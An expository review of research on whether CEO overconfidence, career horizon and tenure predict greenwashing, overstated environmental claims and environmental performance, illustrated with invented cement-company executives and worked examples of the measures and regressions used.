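# CEO overconfidence, career horizon and tenure in environmental claims

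## What counts as an overstated environmental claim, and which facts about the executive are studied

Some of what companies publish about their environmental record and plans is more favorable than the facts support. Researchers in management and finance have studied whether characteristics of the chief executive help predict when this happens. They look mostly at how overconfident the executive is, how many working years the executive has left, and how long the executive has held the post. They disagree about the effect of each.

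In an invented example, Joan Pickard is 60 and has just become chief executive of a cement company. At her first meeting with investors, in October 2026, she says that the company has cut its emissions per tonne of cement by a fifth since 2015, that its plants now run on renewable electricity, and that it will reach net zero by 2050. Net zero means that the company will put no more greenhouse gas into the air than it removes or pays others to remove. Pickard will be 84 in 2050.

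### Greenwashing and decoupling

Greenwashing is communication that makes a company's environmental record or plans look better than they are. Whether Pickard is doing it depends partly on where one draws the line. Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, sort companies by whether they perform well or badly and by whether they talk about it or keep quiet, and they reserve the word for companies that perform badly and talk anyway. A fairly clean cement maker that doubled its achievements in a press release would sit among their "vocal green firms" and escape the charge. Koch and Denner (2025) went through 646 definitions in 332 journal articles and came out with a wider one: a discrepancy between environmental communication and actual practice, in which an organisation presents itself as greener than it is through false, vague, irrelevant or selective information. That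 catches the clean exaggerator too. (Researchers call the opposite discrepancy, where a company looks less green than it is, greenhushing.)

Only 11.1% of the definitions that Koch and Denner collected mention intent, and some scholars explicitly allow for honest mistakes.

Decoupling is a gap between what a company says about its social or environmental conduct and what it does. It also covers matters such as safety and the treatment of staff, so *The Determinants of ESG Decoupling* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) treats greenwashing as the environmental part of it. The gap can be unintentional. A marketing department may misunderstand what the production department told it. Or, as Delmas and Burbano point out, a chief executive may sincerely order a change that a large, old organisation takes years to carry out. If Pickard announces a programme of kiln conversions in good faith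 and emissions have not changed a year later, a researcher comparing words with deeds will record decoupling.

### Past, present and future claims

Pickard's three statements differ in what anyone could check on the day she made them.

- The cut of a fifth since 2015 is a report of past progress. The emissions have already happened, so an auditor with the fuel and production records could check the figure that afternoon.
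- The statement about renewable electricity describes present practice. An auditor could check that as well, though a lot hangs on the wording (does buying certificates from somebody else's wind farm count?).
- Net zero by 2050 is a future-dated claim, a promise or forecast whose truth can be checked only at a later date.

Yu, Luu and Chen (2020) note in *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures* that the data in companies' sustainability reports is often unaudited, so outsiders frequently take the company's word even for things an auditor could check.

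The 2050 promise is harder to judge, because in 2026 there is no fact to compare it with. One can still examine whether anything supports it, and European consumer law now takes this approach. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explain a directive that applies from 27 September 2026 and defines environmental claims to include statements that a company has improved its impact over time. The directive adds a separate test for claims about future performance. According to the law firm De Brauw (2026), such a claim is misleading if it is likely to sway consumers and is not supported by public, verifiable commitments set out in a detailed, realistic plan that an independent expert has verified. The law covers what companies tell consumers. Sustainability reports written for investors typically fall outside it, and Pickard's speech to shareholders probably would too, but the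 same sentence in an advertisement for bags of cement would be covered.

Like the regulator, researchers who study distant promises can check whether Pickard's company has interim targets, a budget and a plan. These show how well supported the promise looks in 2026, but not whether the company will keep it.

### Why one person's background might matter

Upper echelons theory holds that a company's choices reflect the experience and outlook of its leaders. Hambrick and Mason's *Upper Echelons* (1984) claims that managers' backgrounds "partially" predict their organisations' choices and performance. According to Newcastle University's *Upper Echelons Theory*, a 2026 review by Georgios Bekos and Simos Chari, Hambrick and Mason were arguing against the view that inertia and outside constraints leave managers with little influence over what organisations do.

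A chief executive receives more information than anyone could absorb, so her experience and values filter it in three steps. First, they affect where she looks. If Pickard came up through finance, she may notice what lenders want long before she notices developments in kiln chemistry. Second, she takes in only some of what is in view. Third, she interprets that information in light of what she has seen before, and she bases her decision on that interpretation.

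Researchers can rarely observe chief executives' outlook directly, since few will take a psychological test. Instead, they use public facts, such as age and years in post, as stand-ins. The Newcastle University review acknowledges that these stand-ins are noisy, which may explain inconsistent findings. It also reports that the theory predicts best where executives have room to act. For example, chief executives' characteristics had a stronger effect on company performance in the United States than in Japan, where institutions give them less latitude. Similarly, an executive's temperament has less effect on emission cuts when a regulator sets their pace.

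### Overconfidence and its neighbours

Overconfidence means overestimating one's own ability or chance of success, or being too certain of one's judgement. Suppose Pickard is wrong about 2050. Several different states of mind could explain what she said in her speech. She may be overconfident, and think her team can convert kilns faster than any comparable company has. She may be optimistic, and expect carbon capture to become cheap for everyone, including her competitors. She may be narcissistic, and make the announcement for the admiration she needs, with little regard for the odds of success. Or she may be lying, and actually expect the company to miss the target.

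Delmas and Burbano use the single term "optimistic bias" for an inflated view of oneself, undue hope about events and plans, and the illusion of control. But a survey of new entrepreneurs that they cite suggests how to separate overconfidence from optimism. Four in five of the entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, and a third put it at 100%, but on average they gave businesses like their own a 59% chance. Someone who was only optimistic about the market would have given both about the same odds. The 59% may also be too high, but that would be optimism. The gap between the two estimates is close to what researchers mean by overconfidence.

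Narcissism combines the inflated self-view found in overconfidence with a need for attention. This matters for environmental claims because an overconfident executive could be content to convert the kilns without publicizing it, whereas a narcissistic one wants attention for it. Lying differs from all of these because the speaker does not believe what she says.

Many researchers use company records to identify overconfident chief executives with an option-based measure, which classes an executive as overconfident if she keeps stock options that she could already exercise at a large profit. Her salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious person would cash in and spread the risk. An executive who waits presumably expects the shares to rise further under her management. However, she might instead expect a higher price for the company's product, such as cement, or have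 private information. The measure cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it does not directly measure her views on emissions.

### Time left and time served

Career horizon is the time an executive expects to go on working. Researchers rarely know what an executive expects, so they usually subtract the executive's age from an assumed retirement age. If that retirement age is 65, a 60-year-old executive has a horizon of five years. *From dawn to dusk* (Cabreros, de la Fuente and Velasco, 2024) uses age itself as an inverse measure, so older executives are assumed to have shorter horizons.

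Tenure is the number of years an executive has already spent in the post, and it can differ between executives with the same horizon. Dennis Rowe, another invented executive, is also 60 and has run a rival cement company for fifteen years. He and Pickard both have an estimated horizon of five years, but her tenure is close to zero. A study that relies on age will treat the two as identical, even though they would be at opposite ends of the scale in a study that relies on tenure.

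There are reasons to expect Rowe and Pickard to behave differently. Upper echelons research finds that new executives tend to make more changes and that long-serving ones grow attached to the status quo. The same claim can also mean something different depending on which of them makes it. When Rowe reports a fall in emissions since 2015, he is assessing his own performance, whereas Pickard would be assessing her predecessor's.

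Published work can confuse career horizon with tenure. Roberts, Wang and Elamer (2025), in *Do Vice Chancellors' Career Horizon Matter for University Sustainability Performance*, studied the heads of British universities and defined career horizon as the "remaining tenure until retirement", which makes the two terms easy to confuse. In a single sentence of the abstract, they report that shorter horizons harm sustainability performance and take this as a sign that leaders closer to retirement care more about sustainability. A few lines later they refer to "shorter VC tenures" (VC being vice chancellor) instead of shorter horizons. They hypothesised that leaders with less time left do better, but someone who read only the abstract could conclude the reverse, or draw a conclusion about newly appointed leaders that the study did not set out to test.

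An executive's horizon depends on more than age. Decision horizon is the period whose results an executive takes into account, which researchers estimate from age, tenure or language. It can run well past retirement. Pickard may leave in 2031 and still care what the kilns emit in 2050 because she wants people to remember her well. This legacy motive may lead an executive near retirement to invest in results that arrive after she has gone. Forced turnover, the dismissal of a chief executive as distinct from planned retirement, can instead cut a career short. A board that loses patience can end Rowe's career next spring, whatever his age.

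### Scores, gaps and coefficients

Most studies measure the company with a CSR or ESG score, which rates its corporate social responsibility or its environmental, social and governance record. Cabreros and colleagues average the three ESG parts with equal weight, on a scale of 0 to 10. If Pickard's company gets 4 for the environment, 7 for its treatment of people and 8.5 for the way its board works, its overall score is 6.5, which is respectable for a heavy polluter. So a finding that some kind of executive raises ESG scores need not mean that emissions fell. The environmental score alone can also mislead. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Mitigating Climate Change Through Green Investments* reports that a company's size strongly predicts a high environmental score, whatever the company emits.

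To get from scores to greenwashing, researchers subtract. Yu and colleagues took 1,925 large companies and compared each one's standing among its peers on two ratings, a Bloomberg score for how much it discloses and an Asset4 score for how well it performs. A company that stands much higher on disclosure than on performance gets a positive greenwashing score. The asset manager Mirova gives the formula for a similar measure, used on 349 listed Chinese companies:

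greenwashing score = normalised disclosure score − normalised performance score

Normalising puts both ratings on a common scale, usually by counting how many standard deviations a company is above or below the average. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. Suppose cement makers average 50 on both ratings, with a standard deviation of 10 on each. Pickard's company, rated 70 for disclosure and 45 for performance, then scores +2 for disclosure and −0.5 for performance, a gap of 2.5.

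The number is useful but blunt, because it measures how much a company discloses but doesn't test whether the disclosures are true. It is also relative, so if every company in an industry exaggerates equally, it will show no greenwashing. Pickard's promise about 2050 barely changes it, since the promise adds only a line or two of disclosure and the performance rating cannot yet reflect the outcome. Of the 46 studies of ESG decoupling that Cai and colleagues reviewed, 78% used Chinese samples, so much of this evidence reflects China's disclosure rules and patterns of company ownership.

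The last step is to relate the executive to the score, normally by regression, a method that finds the equation which best fits the data. The one that Cabreros and colleagues fitted to 991 European companies is typical:

ESG score = β₀ + β₁ × age + β₂ × age² + controls + year + industry + country + error

Without the squared term, a coefficient β₁ of −0.05 (an invented figure) would mean that a company whose chief executive is ten years older scores half a point lower on average than a company that is the same on everything else in the equation. The squared term allows scores to rise with age and later fall, with the peak at age −β₁/(2β₂). If β₁ were 0.2 and β₂ were −0.002 (also invented), scores would peak at age 50.

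The controls are the other factors a researcher holds constant, here including profitability, size, debt, cash, board composition and the share held by institutional investors. They matter because of the Kleinman Center's point about size. If big companies score well and also tend to appoint older chief executives, a researcher who didn't control for size would mistake its effect for an effect of age.

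Controls account only for factors that were measured. Cabreros and colleagues adjust their margins of error for repeated observations of the same company, but this does not remove lasting differences between companies, such as a founder's long-standing interest in forests. A coefficient also does not establish the direction of influence. Suppose a board decides to clean up its kilns and then hires Joan Pickard, an experienced 60-year-old executive, to do it. The regression would attribute the company's improvement to her age, even though the board made the decision before she arrived.

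## The case that overconfident executives overstate environmental progress

People who expect overconfident executives to overstate environmental progress argue that an executive who overrates her ability to deliver will announce more than her company achieves. She could mislead shareholders about emissions, for example, while believing everything she tells them.

### How a sincere executive ends up with a rosy report

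Suppose Pickard plans to convert six kilns by the end of 2029, at two a year, although comparable companies have managed one a year. She knows their record and thinks her team is better. People tend to rate their own skill as above average, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) lists three conditions that encourage it, and Pickard's kiln programme meets all of them. She picked the project herself, so she is likely to think she can control how it turns out. She is committed to a good result, because her wealth and reputation depend on the company. And it is hard to say how fast an average manager would have cut emissions, because fuel prices, demand for cement and the age of the kilns all affect them.

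Her forecast will therefore be too high. Malmendier and Tate represent the error with a single number, Δ. If an investment of size I has an expected return R(I), the overconfident executive sees

perceived return = R(I) × (1 + Δ)

and a realistic executive has a Δ of zero. Their model is about money, but one can apply the same error to emissions. If the kiln programme would realistically cut emissions by 20% and Pickard's Δ is 0.25, she will forecast a cut of 25%. The executive in the model is trying to do the best she can for her current shareholders. Her only fault is Δ.

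Under the model, her company could also end up doing less than she planned. An overconfident executive thinks the stock market undervalues her company, so she doesn't want to issue new shares. When cash runs short and the company cannot borrow enough, she scales back the project instead. Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large US companies over the period 1980 to 1994 and found that investment rose and fell more closely with cash flow under overconfident chief executives, particularly at companies that relied on issuing shares to raise money. They weren't studying environmental projects, but the same thing could happen to one. Pickard might promise to convert six kilns in a good year for cement, then convert only four when the next year is bad because she won't sell shares to pay for the other two.

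Somebody will probably warn Pickard. Her chief engineer might say that the new kilns need a grid connection that will take four years. But people also tend to credit good outcomes to their own actions and blame bad ones on luck. If the first two kilns are ready on time, she will take this as proof that the engineer was too cautious, and if they are late, she will blame the contractor and leave her forecast unchanged, so she will learn less than she should in either case.

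A less confident executive might still tone down a claim for fear that a journalist or regulator would check it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does overconfident CEO lead to corporate environmental misconducts?*, argue that overconfident chief executives feel less of this fear, because they underrate both the harm a bad event can do to the company and the pressure that authorities and campaigners can apply. Their argument concerns pollution offences, but it also applies to exaggeration, although Pickard doesn't think she is exaggerating and so sees little for anyone to catch.

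The last step is the annual report, which Pickard's staff draft and she approves. The draft says that work has begun on two of the six kilns. She finds this needlessly gloomy and changes it to say that the company is on track to convert all six by 2029, which she believes. This part of the argument comes from Sauerwald and Su (2016), who propose in *CEO Overconfidence and Impression Management Through CSR Reporting* that overconfident chief executives prefer a more positive tone because it matches their view of themselves as above average at managing their company's social responsibility.

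If this account is right, some common remedies will disappoint. Malmendier and Tate point out that better incentives may not help with an overconfident manager, because he already believes he is serving the shareholders. A bonus for hitting the 2029 target would give Pickard a reason to work harder on the kilns, but it wouldn't correct her forecast. Malmendier and Tate suggest a more active board instead.

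### The option-based measure

To test any of this, researchers usually rely on the option-based measure, which Malmendier and Tate introduced.

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share in the company at a fixed price, the exercise price. If the exercise price is $28 and the share now trades at $50, the option is "in the money", and she can buy at $28, sell at $50 and keep the difference. In *Behavioral CEOs* (2015), Malmendier and Tate explain that American executives' options typically last ten years and that executives can almost always exercise all of them after four. They also explain that holding on is especially risky for executives, who cannot trade their options and whose contracts forbid them to bet against the company. An outside investor with a similar option could sell it or protect the gain by betting against the share, but an executive can secure the profit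 only by exercising.

Even a cautious executive would hold an option for a while, because one with years left to run may become more valuable. So researchers use a model of a rational, risk-averse executive to estimate the gain at which she would exercise, and they class executives who hold their options beyond that point as overconfident. For options that have recently become exercisable, the usual threshold is a gain of 67% over the exercise price.

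Suppose Dennis Rowe, Pickard's rival, holds 100,000 exercisable options, his company's filings show that exercising them all would earn him $2.2 million, and the share price is $50.

- His average gain per option is 2,200,000 ÷ 100,000 = $22.
- His average exercise price is therefore 50 − 22 = $28.
- His gain is 22 ÷ 28, or 79% of the exercise price.

Since 79% is above 67%, the measure classes Rowe as overconfident. (Many researchers require this to happen in at least two years, so that one oversight doesn't settle the matter.)

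Rowe can lose the label without doing anything. If the share price slips to $45, his gain falls to $17, which is 61% of $28 and below the threshold. Malmendier and Tate warn about this weakness in measures built on average gains. A researcher who doesn't control for share returns may mistake a company whose shares have done well for one with an overconfident boss. Many researchers had little choice but to use these measures, because until 2006 the main database on American executives' pay did not list the exercise price and expiry date of each batch of options.

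Where such details exist, Malmendier and Tate prefer a test they call Longholder. It classes a chief executive as overconfident if he holds an option into its final year even though it was at least 40% in the money when that year began. The threshold is lower than 67% because an option close to expiry has less time to gain value, which gives the executive less reason to wait. Readers sometimes confuse that 67% with a separate assumption in the calculation, that the executive has 67% of his wealth in company stock. Longholder picked out about 20% of chief executives in the data from 1980 to 1994 and about 40% in later data. When Malmendier and Tate built the later version from two different databases, which should have given the same answer, the correlation between the two was only 0.56. Some executives are therefore in the wrong group, and if the errors are random, they will tend to make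 a real effect of overconfidence look smaller than it is.

Most executives who hold their options too long are unlikely to be acting on favorable inside information about their companies. On average, those in Malmendier and Tate's original study did not earn significantly more by holding than they would have from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

Malmendier and Tate describe work by Clemens Otto, who counted how often each company's voluntary earnings forecasts exceeded its actual earnings. Companies that overestimated more often tended to have chief executives whom the option-based measures also class as overconfident. Earnings forecasts are soon tested against results, and investors watch them closely. If overconfident executives are too optimistic even about earnings, one would expect them to be too optimistic about emissions in 2050. Researchers still dispute what the option-based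 measure captures. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared it with detailed personality assessments and found that it is also associated with lower general ability.

### Reports that are rosier than the record

Su and Sauerwald (2019) test the argument most directly in *CEO overconfidence and CSR decoupling*. They compared the optimism of each company's CSR reporting with its actual social performance, using S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2014. The gap was wider at companies with overconfident chief executives.

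Researchers usually measure tone by having a computer count optimistic and pessimistic words. In *Unveiling the Mystery of Strategic Response*, Huang, Xiong and Liu (2025) calculate a gap much as Yu and colleagues did, but use tone instead of the amount disclosed.

Whether a study measures disclosure or tone can change which company gets the higher greenwashing score. Suppose one cement company reports that emissions fell by 2%, short of its 5% target, and another reports that it "delivered a further year of strong progress" by cutting emissions by 2%. A measure of disclosure might give the first company the higher score because it revealed more. A measure of tone would give the higher score to the second, whose statement an overconfident executive would be more likely to sign. Both statements are true, though, so a wide gap in tone doesn't show that a report contains anything false. An optimistic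 report can also be an early sign of real improvement that the ratings don't yet reflect.

Su and Sauerwald measure CSR as a whole, not the environment alone. Pickard's company could show a gap even if its report overpraised a mediocre training scheme but didn't exaggerate its progress on emissions. Overconfident executives are unlikely to be too optimistic about everything except the environment, but the study doesn't rule that out. The abstract also gives the direction of the relationship but not its size, so the overstatement could be limited to a few overly positive adjectives or be serious enough that investors shouldn't rely on the report.

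Su and Sauerwald also found that boards can help. Overconfidence had less effect on the gap where outside directors, meaning those who don't work for the company, had expertise in CSR and owned shares. One can see why both would matter. A director who has run a kiln conversion would know that two a year is fast, and a director with her own money in the company has a reason to raise it with Pickard before the report goes out. Su and Sauerwald take this as support for their view that a bias in the executive's thinking drives the gap, and that monitoring from inside the company can restrain it. I'd expect the same directors to

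 catch a deliberate lie, however, so the finding fits a dishonest executive about as well as an overconfident one.

Share ownership seems to have opposite effects depending on who holds the shares. In their 2016 paper, which covers S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2013, Sauerwald and Su found that overconfidence had a stronger effect on tone when the chief executive was a large shareholder. They reason that a big stake gives an executive more power to impose her own impressions on the company. Owning shares may therefore make a chief executive harder to contradict, even if it makes directors more watchful. The two papers draw on much the same companies and years, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

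### Overconfidence and broken environmental rules

The gap between a company's environmental claims and its conduct can also widen because its conduct gets worse. Zhang and colleagues examined this in China using records from the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, an environmental organisation that collects reports of violations from government monitoring and other sources. They counted how often each of 2,865 listed companies appeared in the records each year between 2004 and 2016. The average was 2.32. Zijin Mining, a gold producer, was recorded in 2010 for leaking toxic water into a river, and China National Petroleum Corporation appeared 69 times in 2016 alone.

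Zhang and colleagues used pay to measure overconfidence because suitable data on options was hard to get in China. They divided the chief executive's pay by that of the company's top three executives, on the theory that someone who earns far more than her colleagues will feel more important and become more overconfident. They used the previous year's pay so that it came before the violations.

The coefficient on the logarithm of the pay ratio was 0.075. Because the regression models counts, this means that doubling the ratio multiplies the expected number of violations by 2 to the power 0.075, or about 1.05. For an average company, that is roughly one more recorded violation every eight years. If pay had no connection with violations, a result at least this strong would turn up 4.6% of the time (p = 0.046), just under the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

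Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence when they replaced the pay ratio with a test of whether chief executives had added to their holdings of company shares, which is much closer to the option-based measure. Companies whose chief executives had done so had about 7% more violations, with a p-value of 0.003. This second test helps because a chief executive who earns far more than her colleagues may be powerful rather than overconfident. *CEO power and corporate social responsibility decoupling*, which covers US companies from 2002 to 2017, links powerful chief executives to wider gaps between words and deeds.

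The Chinese evidence on boards is weaker than Su and Sauerwald's. Zhang and colleagues found that overconfidence appeared to matter less when a larger share of directors were independent, and more when the chief executive also chaired the board. Both results narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p-values of 0.056 and 0.078), and neither came close after a correction for how companies entered the sample. The researchers also expected a dominant shareholder to restrain an overconfident executive, but found signs of the opposite. They suggest this is because a large owner bears much of the cost of obeying environmental rules, while everyone shares the benefit of cleaner air and water.

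A study of violations cannot show that overconfident executives overstate their environmental progress, because a violation is not a false claim. If one of Pickard's kilns emits more dust than its permit allows, inspectors will record a violation even if she describes the breach on the first page of her annual report. And a company that stays within every limit can still promise net zero by 2050 with no plan for reaching it.

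Studies of environmental violations bear on two parts of the argument. If overconfident executives' companies break more rules, and their reports are at least as positive as other companies', the gap between their reports and their actual records will be wider. Violations also carry a risk of getting caught, which overconfident executives supposedly underestimate. A violation record is more concrete than a rating agency's opinion, though it still depends on which companies officials inspect and what they publish.

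Andrikopoulos, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *CFO overconfidence, environmental violations and firm performance*, found a similar pattern among chief financial officers. Companies with overconfident finance chiefs were more likely to commit environmental violations, and the violations hurt the companies' long-term performance. The study covered nearly 600 US companies over 17 years, according to Stephen Beech's news article *How cocky money managers are secretly destroying the planet*. Finance chiefs seldom make public claims about net zero, but they may well decide whether to fund new dust filters, so the finding is evidence about companies' conduct and only weak evidence about their claims.

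Violation rates also vary greatly by industry. Heriot-Watt University's *Over confidence in finance bosses leads to environmental rule breaking* gives rates of about 62% for air transport and petroleum and 10.6% for technology and telecoms. Andrikopoulos and colleagues controlled for industry.

There is also evidence that overconfident chief executives invest less in CSR. The Conversation's *Overconfident CEOs are less socially responsible* describes a study that found this among 3,478 chief executives at 2,138 US companies, using an option-based measure of overconfidence. The article compares CSR to insurance because it softens the market's reaction when something goes wrong, and an executive who doesn't expect anything to go wrong sees less need to pay for it. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Societal Costs of CEO Overconfidence* recounts a study that instead judged 464 chief executives' self-regard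 from press coverage. It also found that the more highly executives thought of themselves, the less CSR their companies did. Both studies measure CSR broadly, so they don't show whether overconfident executives neglect emissions in particular. Other researchers have found that overconfident executives invest more in CSR. Jannis Kreinhop reviewed 62 studies of overconfidence and CSR and found positive, negative and mixed effects, partly because researchers measure both in such different ways, according to Universität Hamburg's *Neue Publikation* (2026).

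## The case that overconfident executives act more or say less

Some researchers expect overconfident chief executives to do more for the environment than cautious ones, because overrating their chances may help them commit to unproven projects, such as a new type of kiln. Others expect them to say less about the environment, because an executive who feels secure has little reason to seek anyone's approval.

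### A kiln that cautious executives would refuse

Suppose an engineering firm offers Pickard a type of electric kiln that nobody has yet run at full scale, for $100 million. A realistic chief executive, allowing for the chance that it never works properly, expects it to earn $90 million and turns it down. Pickard, whose Δ is 0.25, expects it to earn 90 × 1.25 = $112.5 million and signs the contract.

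The overconfident CEO's investment in the kiln loses her shareholders $10 million on average, but it lowers emissions. Although she will announce a bigger cut than she delivers, her company can still expect to cut more than a rival that refused the kiln and promised nothing. She will rank below that rival in a study of the gap between words and deeds, but above it in a study of emissions cuts.

Arena, Michelon and Trojanowski (2017), in *Big egos can be green*, tested whether hubris, meaning extreme self-confidence and pride, is linked to environmental innovation. In a summary for LSE's business blog, they explain that green innovations tend to earn less than other innovations and take longer to pay off. An executive who overestimates the chance of success will worry less about both. In hand-collected data on the chief executives of UK companies in sensitive industries such as oil, tobacco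 and paper, they found more environmental innovation where the chief executive was more hubristic.

The effect was stronger in companies with spare resources and weaker in uncertain markets. That makes sense for Pickard, who can't buy an experimental kiln if the company can't afford it, however sure she is that it will work. But innovation is only a step towards lower emissions, because a company can develop a low-carbon cement and still sell mostly the old kind.

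### Optimistic executives and lower emissions

Das and Saha (2025), in *Leading Organisational Sustainability*, studied emissions themselves, at 1,600 listed US companies from 2010 to 2020. They call the trait optimism and distinguish it from overconfidence, but measure it with stock options, much as other researchers measure overconfidence. The main difference is that they use the size of the gain on the options instead of a 67% threshold. Dennis Rowe, whose options were 79% in the money, would score 0.79.

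In a simple comparison across companies, one extra point of optimism was associated with about 21% lower emissions. When Das and Saha compared each company only with itself in other years, and allowed for changes that affected all companies in a given year, the figure shrank to just under 3%. Most of the original difference therefore reflected the kinds of company whose executives hold valuable options. For example, a software company whose shares have tripled may have a very "optimistic" chief executive, but its emissions are low because of its industry.

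The remaining 3% is also hard to interpret. Das and Saha's score rises and falls with the share price, which is the weakness Malmendier and Tate warned about, and the controls don't include share returns. Investors may simply have bid up companies that were already getting cleaner.

Some of their other results are weaker than their tables suggest. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error, a measure of how far it might be off by chance. The estimates for total emissions and for emissions from purchased electricity meet this threshold. The estimates for total emissions per dollar of revenue and for emissions by suppliers and customers are only about 1.3 times their standard errors, but Das and Saha mark both as significant.

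They also tried to show that optimism causes the reduction by using the previous year's optimism to predict the current year's, but in their printed figures it predicts almost nothing. One of the resulting estimates, taken literally, would mean that one extra point of optimism cuts emissions by 99%. This is a working paper, so a later version may correct these problems.

Even if the main result holds, it may not apply to cement. Das and Saha found the reduction among cleaner companies, and their estimate for heavy polluters was close to zero.

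Kwabi, Fulgence and Adamolekun, in *CEO hubris and corporate carbon footprint*, had far more data, with 160,115 annual observations of companies in 41 countries between 2000 and 2021. They also found lower emissions under overconfident chief executives. However, they rejected the option-based measure, on the grounds that an executive's decision to exercise can depend on other things, such as power or the need for money. They used an index with one point for each of the following, and divided the total by five:

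- a share of top executives' pay above the median for the sector
- tenure above the sector median
- a shareholding above the sector median
- also chairing the board
- holding several outside directorships while insiders fill much of the company's own board

The index mostly measures power. If Rowe is well paid, owns a lot of shares and chairs his board, then with his fifteen years in the post he scores 0.8. Pickard, in her first month, might score zero, although she is the one who thinks she can convert kilns at twice the usual speed. Kwabi and colleagues argue that power leads to overconfidence, which may be true, but their country averages suggest that the index also picks up local customs about ownership and boards. Indonesian chief executives average 0.996 and American ones 0.31. It is hard to believe that nearly every Indonesian chief executive is overconfident and that American ones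 are unusually modest.

Tenure is a particular problem because an index that counts it as evidence of overconfidence can't show whether the two have separate effects. The option-based measure has a milder version of this problem. In Das and Saha's data, longer-serving chief executives had slightly higher optimism scores (a correlation of about 0.1).

As in Das and Saha's study, the effect shrank when Kwabi and colleagues accounted for lasting differences. In their main model, the coefficient for a board with no women went from −0.425 to −0.055 on a logarithmic measure of emissions. For emissions relative to the company's assets, it went from −0.295 to 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero. The reduction in emissions was larger on boards with more women, and in models without the board's make-up, emissions were still lower on both measures. The effect more likely reflects executives'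 power than their overconfidence.

### Seeing no need to explain

A company publishes environmental information partly to reassure people who could hurt it, such as regulators, lenders and people living near its plants. A chief executive who is certain that dust from her company's kilns will never cause a scandal has less to gain from publishing the dust figures. She may also think she can manage without these people's goodwill.

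*When Confidence Backfires* (2025) tests this idea on 32,191 annual observations of Chinese listed companies from 2008 to 2022. The researchers scored each company's disclosures on 16 items, including pollutant emissions, energy savings and sewage fees, giving more credit for monetary figures than for descriptions. The maximum score was 24 points, and the average was about four. As a stand-in for overconfidence, they used the share of all managers' pay that went to the top three.

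Companies with a higher pay share disclosed less. A rise of one standard deviation in the pay share lowered the disclosure score by 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 0.06 standard deviations), or roughly a quarter of one point out of 24. Even moving from the lowest pay share in the sample to the highest would lower a company's score by only about one point. The researchers call the effect substantial because it is 6.7% of the average score, but that percentage looks large mainly because the average company disclosed so little.

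The pattern seems robust. It held when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, and when they instead identified overconfident managers by profit forecasts that usually turned out too high. It was stronger in companies with more executives who had an environmental background. The researchers think these executives trust themselves to handle environmental risks and so see less point in telling outsiders about them. The pattern was weaker where local government put more emphasis on the environment and where press coverage was more critical, as one would expect if overconfident managers disclose mainly when forced to.

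However, a company that discloses less may still boast as much, since it can drop its emissions tables and keep its cheerful tone. The scoring also combines statements with actions, since companies earn points for certificates, awards and environmental subsidies. A company may score badly because it has none of these to report.

Other studies disagree about whether overconfidence makes companies disclose less. *When Confidence Backfires* cites a 2021 study by Lee, which found that overconfident chief executives of South Korean companies were more likely to disclose greenhouse gas emissions voluntarily. It also cites work by He and colleagues on China's low-carbon pilot areas, where managerial overconfidence was associated with poorer carbon information. Overconfident executives may disclose more because they expect good results, or less because they expect no trouble, and theory alone doesn't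 settle which effect is larger.

### Doing less as well

The same sense of security could make an executive neglect the work itself. *Corporate social responsibility and CEO confidence* (McCarthy, Oliver and Song, 2017) reports the study of 3,478 US chief executives that The Conversation described. Overconfident executives tended to do less corporate social responsibility (CSR). The study tested two predictions. If CSR works like insurance, overconfident executives should do less of it because they feel secure. If they are really narcissists, they should do more because it brings admiration. The results favoured the insurance explanation.

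*Corporate Social Responsibility and CEO Confidence (Digest Summary)* (Bilney, 2017) reports that the study used ratings of seven areas. The negative relationship with CEO confidence was stronger for community, diversity, human rights and the environment as a group than for governance, employee relations and product quality. Product quality improved with confidence, which Bilney takes as a sign that overconfident executives are better innovators. Pickard might therefore develop a better cement but neglect the river beside the plant.

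Tang, Qian and colleagues make the fullest case that overconfident executives neglect social responsibility in *How CEO Hubris Affects Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility*, the study of executives' press coverage that INSEAD Knowledge recounted. They argue that hubristic executives overestimate their own ability to solve problems and the resources their companies have, so they underestimate how much they depend on employees, customers and neighbours. They also argue that these executives, unlike narcissists, care little for applause. Using companies in the S&P 1500 from 2001 to 2010, they tested good and bad deeds separately, since a company can fund a nature reserve and pollute a river in the same year. They found substantial support for their predictions that hubris reduces good deeds and increases bad ones.

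Some evidence suggests that responsible activities do provide the insurance these executives forgo. Tang and colleagues cite an event study of 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003, which found that companies with a record of such activities were better protected from the fallout.

Tang and colleagues found that hubris reduced CSR more in companies with spare resources and in more certain markets. Arena and colleagues found that it increased green innovation more in much the same conditions. These results seem contradictory, but spare resources and a more certain market may leave an executive free to follow her inclinations. If so, an overconfident one will put money into technology she believes in and take it away from activities meant mainly to please other people.

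The findings on competition are harder to explain. Tang and colleagues reasoned that tough competition makes a company depend more on outsiders, that even a hubristic executive will notice this, and that hubris should then do less harm. *When Confidence Backfires* shares the premise about competition but argues that overconfident managers won't notice, so they should fall further behind their competitors in disclosure. Both sets of researchers found what they expected and took it as support for the view that overconfident executives undervalue outsiders. Perhaps competition does affect American CSR and Chinese disclosure differently, but neither result gives much support to a view that can accommodate both.

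A newer and wider study, *Managerial overconfidence and corporate environmental, social, and governance performance* (Ogundipe, Daugaard and colleagues, 2026), also finds neglect. It used companies from 51 countries between 2009 and 2018. Those with overconfident chief executives had weaker environmental policies, poorer social results and more governance controversies. Ogundipe and colleagues report that overconfident executives took more risks and that this helps explain the weaker scores. The result weakens the hope that bold executives will invest in green technology, because it suggests that they mostly take their risks elsewhere. Those who do invest in it may also take risks that harm the environment.

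Unlike studies that find neglect, Bao and Li's *CEO Overconfidence in Real Estate Markets* found better CSR performance under overconfident chief executives at US real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and pay most of their income to shareholders. This result may not carry over to heavy industry, because saving energy in an office building is much less risky than installing an electric kiln.

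### How both can fall while the gap grows

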